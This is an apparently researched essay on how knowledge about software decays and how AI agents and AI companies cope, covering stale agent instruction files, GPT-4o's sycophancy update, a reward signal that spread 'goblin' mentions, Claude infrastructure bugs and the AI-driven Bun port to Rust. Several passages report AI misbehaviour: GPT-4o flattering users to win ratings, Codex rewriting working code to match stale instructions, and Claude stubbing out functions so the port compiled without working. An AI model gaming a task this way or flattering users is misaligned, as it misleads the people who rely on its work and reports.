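
A check for missing names finds only the simplest errors. It would have passed a document explaining Knight's flag, because the flag was still in use and only its meaning had changed.

Surveys suggest that programmers know their documents are unreliable. Tan and colleagues cite two, including one by Lethbridge, Singer and Forward (2003), in which more than two thirds of participants believed that their system's documentation was outdated. Lethbridge and colleagues also found that people still get a good deal of use from outdated documents. A description of a system's overall structure, for example, can stay roughly right long after the details have changed. Comments sit inside the code they describe, but they also lag behind changes to it, according to earlier research reviewed in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026).

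In a 1994 essay on software ageing, the computer scientist David Parnas described the long-term effect of changes that don't fit a program's original design, like the later additions to Naur's compiler. Programmers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions, and the documents become less accurate with each change. Leaving the program alone doesn't help either. Meir Lehman, who began to publish his laws of software evolution in the 1970s, observed that a program in use must keep changing to remain useful, and that it grows more complex unless somebody works to simplify it.

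### Knowledge that leaves with people

If the documents are wrong, programmers can ask whoever wrote the code, provided that person is still around. The "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated the truck factor from the history of who changed which file. Their procedure, as summarized in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), identifies the experts on each file, then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats the removal until more than half the files have no expert. If one person is the only expert on 40 of 100 files and another is the only expert on 20, removing both leaves 60 files without an expert, so the truck factor is 2.

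Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular GitHub projects, and for most of them the result was one or two people. They also surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had found the main authors. Only 53% at least partly agreed with the truck factor itself, so the method is better at finding experts than at predicting what happens when they leave. Some projects do survive such departures, and according to *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), the people who take over are often users who want to save the software.

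Having many contributors doesn't fully solve the problem, because each may know little about the code. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird and colleagues, 2011) examined minor contributors to Windows Vista and Windows 7, defined as people who had made less than 5% of a component's changes. Components with more minor contributors had more failures, even after accounting for size and complexity. The study doesn't prove that inexperience caused the failures, since troublesome components may also attract more people to fix them. An AI agent that starts each session without memory of the last one is in much the same position as a minor contributor, however many changes it made in earlier sessions.

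### Instruction files for AI agents

Many programmers now write documents for such agents. A file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md sits in a project's repository, which stores the project's code and the history of every change. The agent's scaffold loads the file at the start of each session. The file typically contains a map of the folders, commands for building and testing the program, and rules for writing code.

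*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports an October 2026 count of these files in 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. Of all the projects, 26.3% had them, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. AI models sorted 341,852 statements from the files. About 74% of the instructions came without a reason, and only 10.8% of the projects with files cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions. The models agreed with a human reviewer only moderately on some categories, so these last two figures are approximate.

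The files have so far made little difference to whether agents succeed. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran four agents on 438 programming tasks. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while AI-generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. None of these effects was statistically significant. AI-generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%, because agents followed the instructions and so ran more tests and read more code. Overviews of the codebase did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

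Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the agents narrowly failed, the cause was usually a design or programming mistake that no fact from the file would have prevented. The study was small and would have missed even a 30-point difference in success nearly half the time.

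One of Khatri's files included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which an agent could not easily learn by reading the code. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt instead of 2.4 and took about 30% longer to finish. This comes from only a few tasks, and Codex showed no such difference. Still, the result fits the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to leave out whatever the agent can find for itself.

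### How the instructions go stale

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied the checker from Tan and colleagues' study to instruction files. It flagged outdated names in 23.0% of 356 projects, but only 64% of the flagged names in a sample were real errors. These files are also young, so they have had less time to become outdated than older documentation.

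Developers differ in how well they maintain these files. Half of the 155 files in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) had never changed. *Agent READMEs* (2025), however, describes active editing, and Zarzycki found later edits in about four fifths of projects with such files. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders against the code and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. By the end of the study, developers or their agents had corrected or removed 61% of the mentions that became outdated when code moved, mostly in the same change that moved the code. Mentions they missed then usually stayed wrong.

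Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less reliable. The code already broke at least 33 of 184 such rules when they were written. One project banned a library from its business code, which already used it in 107 places. Several of these rules described a change that the team wanted or had only begun, though the wording often didn't make this clear.

### What agents do with a wrong instruction

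*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with outdated instructions from three real projects. The researchers added small bugs to the code and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix the bugs, with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed.

One of the instructions was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the folder's old location in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents usually passed its output through another program to shorten it, and that program reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of the repair tested nothing. The output still included a message that the folder was missing, and Sonnet recovered every time. It averaged 7.8 actions per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct.

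Agents fixed nearly all the bugs in every version of the experiment, so anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem. In 732 runs, no agent corrected the outdated line in the instruction file or recommended correcting it. The agents did what the researchers had asked, which was only to fix a bug. But the next agent would run into the same outdated line, since it would not remember the earlier run.

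A wrong instruction can do more damage when following it causes no error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code, for instance about how to record messages. When agents had to add a feature, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

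At least in Claude's case, the agent failed more in judgement than in comprehension, because it had noticed the contradiction. Xu and Wu think this happened because developers train models to prioritise instructions over anything they read in files, which protects the models against malicious text. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to follow the code if it disagreed with the documentation, the agents did so in 91.4% of choices, and every run passed its tests.

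Where the code and the written instructions disagreed in Xu and Wu's projects, the code was always right, but Ghimire and Damian's rules show that the instructions can be right instead. If a team has written "do not use this library" because it is gradually removing the library, an agent that follows the existing code will add more uses of it. Because the contradiction looks the same in both cases, the agent needs to know whether the instruction is outdated or describes a change the team is still making. A short reason beside the rule would usually be enough.

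### Which reasons a later reader can recover

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) calls the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information survives for 63 changes from five well-known Java projects. They read everything linked to each change on GitHub, including the programmer's summary, bug reports, reviews and comments in the code.

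| Information about the change | Changes with a record of it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| What it was meant to achieve | 61 |
| Why it was necessary | 34 |
| Alternatives that the programmers considered | 9 |
| Which alternative they selected | 4 |
| Evidence that it worked as intended | 2 |
| Side effects | 2 |
| Constraints on how they could make it | 0 |

The reasons for a change are often scattered. One programmer summarized a change as "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a feature of secure internet connections). The feature could crash programs on one version of Android, but that explanation was in a comment elsewhere in the code and in two bug reports. An AI could read all of these quickly. The tool that Sun and colleagues built from a language model found 93.2% of the sentences that contained a goal, need or alternative, although only about half of the sentences it selected were relevant.

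No tool can find a reason that nobody wrote down. Some of the blanks in the table may be harmless, because a small change may have had no serious alternatives or constraints. The researchers also left out very large changes and did not search chats or mailing lists, where programmers may have discussed more of their reasons. But whoever changes the code next needs to know the constraints, because they determine which apparent improvements are unsafe.

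A careful reader of Knight's old code could have worked out what Power Peg did and that it no longer received the share count. The change history, if Knight had kept it, would have shown when that happened. Comparing the old and new versions would have revealed the flag's two meanings, and inspecting the servers would have shown which one lacked the update. If asked to look, an AI with access to all of this might have found the danger much faster than a person.

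The SEC found that Knight chose to leave Power Peg in place in 2003, but its order doesn't explain why. If nobody at Knight recorded the reason, a later engineer, human or AI, could only guess at it, or delete the code from a copy of the system and see what broke. If Knight had kept the code because of a rare market condition, the test would reveal this only if it happened to include that condition.

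## When AI companies misjudged changes to their own models

Knight's engineers had lost track of code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. AI companies have misjudged changes they made only days or weeks before, when they could still read the records and ask the people responsible. An AI with full access to such a company's records would start with what the company knew, which was sometimes not enough to predict or explain its model's behavior.

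### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

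OpenAI builds such an update from many small training adjustments, which it often tests separately and then combines in one model. The model first learns to imitate good replies. During reinforcement learning, it then writes its own replies, several reward signals score them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might score whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and a third whether users like it. The result depends on how much each signal counts towards the total score.

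OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 1 point in favour of the flattering reply. The frank reply still scores 1 point higher after any one change, but after all three the flattering reply scores 1 point higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem, and testing every combination soon takes too many training runs. Ten changes have 1,024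 possible combinations, each of which needs its own run.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and it also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though its published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

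The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could therefore be expected to do well on the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good test results and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

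OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Unlike Knight, OpenAI had an old version that was still safe to run, so it could end the problem without knowing the cause.

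OpenAI's explanation changed within days. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes, but called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might also explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt to counter the problem, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

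An AI with access to all of OpenAI's records would have found the reward signals, the test results and the testers' doubts. It might have noticed that the A/B test overlapped with the training and proposed a test for sycophancy. But nobody had measured how sycophantic the combined model was, so the AI, like OpenAI's own staff, would have had to run the model to find out.

### Changing anything changes everything

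Google engineers had described this kind of problem ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They argued that systems that learn from data are quick to build but expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work they create for later by working fast now, for instance by leaving out tests. In machine learning, much of this debt is hard to see in the code, because the system's behaviour also depends on its data.

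In ordinary software, programmers can specify what one part must do and then change its code without affecting the rest. This works less well for a learned system, since people use machine learning when they can't specify the behaviour they want. Sculley and colleagues call the result the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a developer alters one input to a model and retrains it, the model may use all its other inputs differently.

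A very small model shows why. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of dollars, from its floor area in square metres and its number of rooms:

price = 3 × area + 20 × rooms.

If flats have on average one room for every 25 square metres, the number of rooms is about area / 25. A developer who removes the number of rooms and retrains the model will get roughly

price = (3 + 20/25) × area = 3.8 × area.

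The number for floor area rose from 3 to 3.8, although the developer didn't change it directly. It now also accounts for part of the missing input's effect. Training a language model adjusts up to trillions of such numbers together, and nobody can work out the effects by hand, as one can in this example.

CACE also applies to the choice of training data, the settings of the learning process and when training stops. Even correcting an error can make a model's predictions worse. If one of its inputs has always been too high, the model will have learned to compensate, and it will keep compensating after another team fixes the input. Similarly, if developers train a second model to correct the errors of the first, improving either one can make the whole system less accurate. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock".

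These dependencies are also hard to find. A compiler can list which pieces of code use which others, but tools that did the same for data were much rarer when Sculley and colleagues wrote. One system may use another's predictions, for instance by reading them from a log, without the other system's owners knowing.

The paper draws on experience at Google rather than measurements. It was written before large language models existed, about systems such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. CACE is more defensible if it means that developers can't tell in advance which other behaviours a change will affect, so they have to measure more than the one they meant to improve. Taken literally, it is an exaggeration, because nobody could improve a model if every change had large effects on everything. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring results separately for different kinds of input,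 and removing inputs one at a time to see which matter.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

In a later case, a change affected behaviour far from its target. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked them to include it. The increase did not look alarming, and the cause remained unknown for months.

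After GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often, OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option was "Nerdy". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as other replies.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during training, some mentioning goblins or gremlins and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned these creatures, so OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding metaphors about them.

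The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI had also reused replies written by its models as examples for further training, which could reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

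OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction to limit mentions of goblins.

So a reward for an optional feature of earlier models partly explains GPT-5.5's behaviour. An AI reading GPT-5.5's training recipe would have had little reason to look at that reward, at least until somebody noticed the habit. But the case also counts against a strong version of CACE, because OpenAI did eventually trace the behaviour to one signal. It did so by counting words and comparing replies, without working out how the weights produced mentions of goblins.

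### Claude's three bugs in 2025

Companies also misjudge changes to the ordinary software that runs a model. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, and some suspected that the company had secretly changed them. The cause turned out to be three separate bugs, none of them in the weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarize the company's postmortem, a report on what went wrong:

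- **Wrong servers.** A routing error related to the context window sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Corrupted text.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, caused errors as the model produced tokens. Some replies contained odd characters or broken code. This affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
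- **Poor choice of tokens.** To pick the next token, the software first narrows the choice to the most probable ones, using an approximate method. A hidden bug in the compiler for Google's chips made this step go wrong, so the software chose poor tokens too often. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The earliest bug, apparently the routing error, began on 5 August and got worse from 29 August, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic announced on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, that it had found the causes of all the reported problems, though it had opened its investigation only in early September.

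Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments. The three bugs overlapped but caused different symptoms on different chips, so users' reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's checks missed the bugs at first, and the company said detailed reports from users helped isolate them.

A bug that affects only some requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose it affects 16% of requests and makes those replies wrong 10 percentage points more often. Overall accuracy then falls by only 1.6 points. On a test of 500 questions, of which the model normally gets 70% right, the typical random variation in the score is

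√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02,

or 2 points. One run of the test could not distinguish the bug from bad luck.

Anthropic promised more numerous and more sensitive evaluations. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted by InfoQ, thought this overlooked a simpler remedy, which was to test individual parts automatically. He saw no sign of such tests, and the company's test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to read them. An automatic test for the faulty step could compare the approximate choice of tokens with the exact one, and writing it would not require understanding the model.

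### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring with Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the scaffold.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before it replies, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed. Users turned out to prefer quality, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

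The change of 26 March was meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The model receives only what the scaffold sends, so it could not directly see what was missing. The deletions also prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

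This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product. It arose from how three parts of the system interacted, and only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this instruction lowered performance on one of them by 3%. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

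InfoQ (2026) explains that part of the trouble was that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the program from its customers. Meanwhile, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the agent's actions and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms largely match. Laurenzo was able to detect a change in behaviour by measuring it, without access to the model's weights or Anthropic's internal records.

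### How many of these mistakes AI can catch

AI reviewers can already find some mistakes that a system's authors miss. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai before they reached users. The engineers who wrote that code were highly skilled and knew the system well, so this is good evidence that even experts can benefit from a reviewer who did not write the code.

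The other two thirds would still have got through. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning is a more detailed test. Automated review missed it at the time, but when Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 succeeded when it had the other code repositories it needed for context, so better access and a better model both helped. Anthropic also knew by then which repositories were relevant, and a reviewer looking at a new change would have to work that out.

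One case offers evidence about diagnosis. Claude traced training crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic places this task in its most open-ended category, where Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the success, so the exact figure is uncertain. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

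Success was easy to recognize in both of these tasks because the jobs stopped crashing or the errors stopped appearing. The GPT-4o update had no such clear sign until someone thought to check for flattery.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to investigate next. It picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher, trying to explain a problem such as a crashing training run, had chosen a poor next step. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of these cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

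OpenAI measures the same kind of work with 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which is below the level at which OpenAI would consider rating a model's ability to improve AI as "High". OpenAI has misjudged its tests as well as its models. It dropped an older test of self-improvement after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions.

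The debugging evaluation also includes six tasks closer to the GPT-4o case. In these, the model isn't told what to look for and has to rediscover bad behaviour, or a faulty training environment, that OpenAI's researchers had found in real experiments.

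## AI rewriting a large program it did not write: Bun in 2026

In May 2026 Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, so Claude was rewriting part of the software its own scaffold runs on. Claude had not written the original code, which was several times too long to fit in one context window.

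The engineer was Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the job in detail, including the mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison independently confirmed one part of this account when he searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 files from the new version of Bun (Willison, 2026).

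### Why Sumner wanted a new language

The old code was in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program may crash. Bun had many of these bugs, partly because its Zig code had to work with JavaScript, which manages memory automatically. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such bugs and adds most of the instructions for releasing memory.

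Sumner decided to keep Bun's design and translate the code almost line by line, leaving style improvements for later. Anyone who knew the Zig code could then find their way around the Rust code.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude then traced how the program used each field of its data structures and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory had to last. The Zig code mostly left this unstated, but Rust needs it to check the program. Making the table took much of the understanding that the port required.

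After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that a function released memory that another library still had to use.

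At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which copies of Claude divided up by section of the program. Once they had fixed the errors, they worked on getting Bun to start, then on its individual commands, and finally on its tests. A single task might be one file, one group of errors or one failing test, so no copy needed to look at the whole program.

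This still took a lot of reading. Claude processed 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and wrote 690 million, a ratio of more than eight to one. At ten tokens a line, the input was about 1,100 times as long as the original program, though it also included the new code, error messages and test results. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for customers. People take so long to understand code partly because they read slowly, whereas Anthropic could pay for more reading here.

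### What the tests checked

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. If Claude had needed to translate the tests too, it could have made the same mistake in the program and in the test that should have caught it.

On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip. Claude had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that they were running.

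That check was worthwhile because Claude had already satisfied an earlier instruction without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing useful. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

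### What broke anyway

By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 regressions it knew of, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does something different.

One line of Bun's code added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the whole line always runs. The Rust version that Claude chose runs only in debug builds, which programmers use to find bugs. The released program therefore never added the file, so Bun sometimes failed to update a web page while a developer was editing it.

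In another case, Claude used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later stage of the port would supply the right number, but no later stage did. The lower value cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

A careful reader comparing the two versions could have found either mistake without deep knowledge of why Bun works as it does. The damage to Naur's compiler was different, because each addition ignored what the existing design could already do. Claude had little opportunity to make that kind of mistake, since it wasn't changing the design.

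The port also achieved its purpose. In Sumner's test, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, while the new version was using 0.6. The new version fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

### What the engineer had to supply

Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone, and so held what Naur called the program's theory. Sumner chose the new language, decided to port everything at once, and knew which Zig patterns would cause trouble. When something went wrong during the port, Sumner changed the instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. Sumner also compared much of the Rust with the original and decided when it was ready to merge. The project already had tests, which mattered at least as much as Sumner's involvement.

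Sumner estimated that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the whole codebase about a year, but nobody tested that estimate. Nobody repeated the port without Sumner either, so it is hard to say how much of this knowledge Claude could have worked out for itself. It could probably have worked out a good deal, since most of the guide concerned the two languages and code that Claude could read. Choosing what to port and what to leave alone depended more on knowing Bun's users and the team's plans.

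### GitHub's port of its Copilot software

GitHub did a similar rewrite of the Copilot runtime, the scaffold that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its AI coding assistant. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), coding agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about 14.5 weeks. In GitHub's own benchmarks, it ran three to six times as fast as the old TypeScript version when both ran as separate programs.

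Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that rewriting the GitHub Copilot runtime took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of lead engineer Stephen Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. He had help from teammates, who reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs.

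Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, whereas Toub replaced the Copilot runtime one component at a time, and GitHub published 135 releases along the way. Replacing components gradually requires temporary code to connect old and new parts, which is why Sumner avoided it, but it leaves fewer recent changes to check when something breaks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, the proposed changes that colleagues review before they join the main code. They averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of them. GitHub relied on automated tests as well as its reviewers.

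### Why a port is easier to check than a redesign

For a port, the old program is a complete reference for correct behaviour, because anyone unsure what the new version should do can run the old one and see. When the developers of the web browser Ladybird had AI agents translate about 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine, they required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output, as Willison recounts. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs both versions on the same inputs. It also plants errors in the new version to see whether the tests catch them.

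Bun's tests missed the 19 regressions, but in each case the old version showed what should have happened. Somebody still has to think of trying the right input to find a regression, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents overlook an old system's hidden behaviour. A faithful port also preserves old mistakes. Claude copied a small counting error from the Zig code, and the wrong value of 64 then made the error much easier to trigger.

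A redesigned program is meant to behave differently from the old one, so comparing the two can't show whether a difference is a fault or an improvement. Somebody has to decide what the new program should do and work out which of the old behaviors other people depend on. Tests can then check whether the program follows those decisions, but not whether the decisions were good.

Much engineering work falls between the two. The 800 fixes that Claude shipped at Anthropic in April 2026 were meant to change behaviour. The drop in errors shows that they worked overall, but not that each one left everything else unchanged. A person would have needed an estimated four years, which is little more than one working day per fix, so the project consisted of many small repairs rather than one large change to the design. Anthropic cites the project as an example of long-postponed work that would otherwise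 not have happened.

Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, judged their rewrite by a looser standard than GitHub or Sumner did. They had a language model translate OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, far too few for a line-by-line copy. They used public agent benchmarks to guide revisions, and the Python version later gained features that the original lacked. These benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its tasks, not how, so they allow the new version to work differently from the original but can miss the loss of any behaviour that the tasks don't use.

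### Why AI slowed down experienced developers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, according to METR's summary as quoted by Willison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects in early 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each.

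Understanding code takes the average professional developer more than half of their time, but these developers had done most of that work years earlier, so AI could save them little time on it. The AI tools started each task with only what was in the files.

For many changes, an AI needs information that is not in the files. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, writes that an old system's repository no longer fully describes its behavior, because some of the knowledge is in people's heads and some of the constraints are in other teams' expectations. An experienced maintainer may know, for example, that users rely on an odd feature, or that the project rejected the same idea three years ago. The maintainer has to explain this to the AI or correct code that ignores it, and for an hour-long task either may take longer than writing the change by hand. Sumner also spent three hours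 explaining things, but that was little time compared with the work of rewriting half a million lines by hand.

This explanation is plausible, though the 19% slowdown may have had other causes, such as the weaker models of the time. It is also consistent with the instruction files that many projects now include for agents, although tests have so far found that these files have little effect on success.

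The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) reports that the results are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. The main reason is that more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI, so the data probably left out the people who gained most from using it.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially. Some participants withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Many now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. AI has very likely gone from slowing developers down in early 2025 to speeding them up, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were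 actually slower* quotes METR's caution that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Faster work without better understanding

Programmers who don't know the code should gain more from AI, since it can do some of the reading for them. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues tested this with 15 graduate students and a web application of 3,818 lines that none of them had seen. Each student had 30 minutes to add one feature without Copilot and another 30 to add a similar feature with it. After each feature, they answered questions about how the application worked.

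| Average result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first part of the task | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
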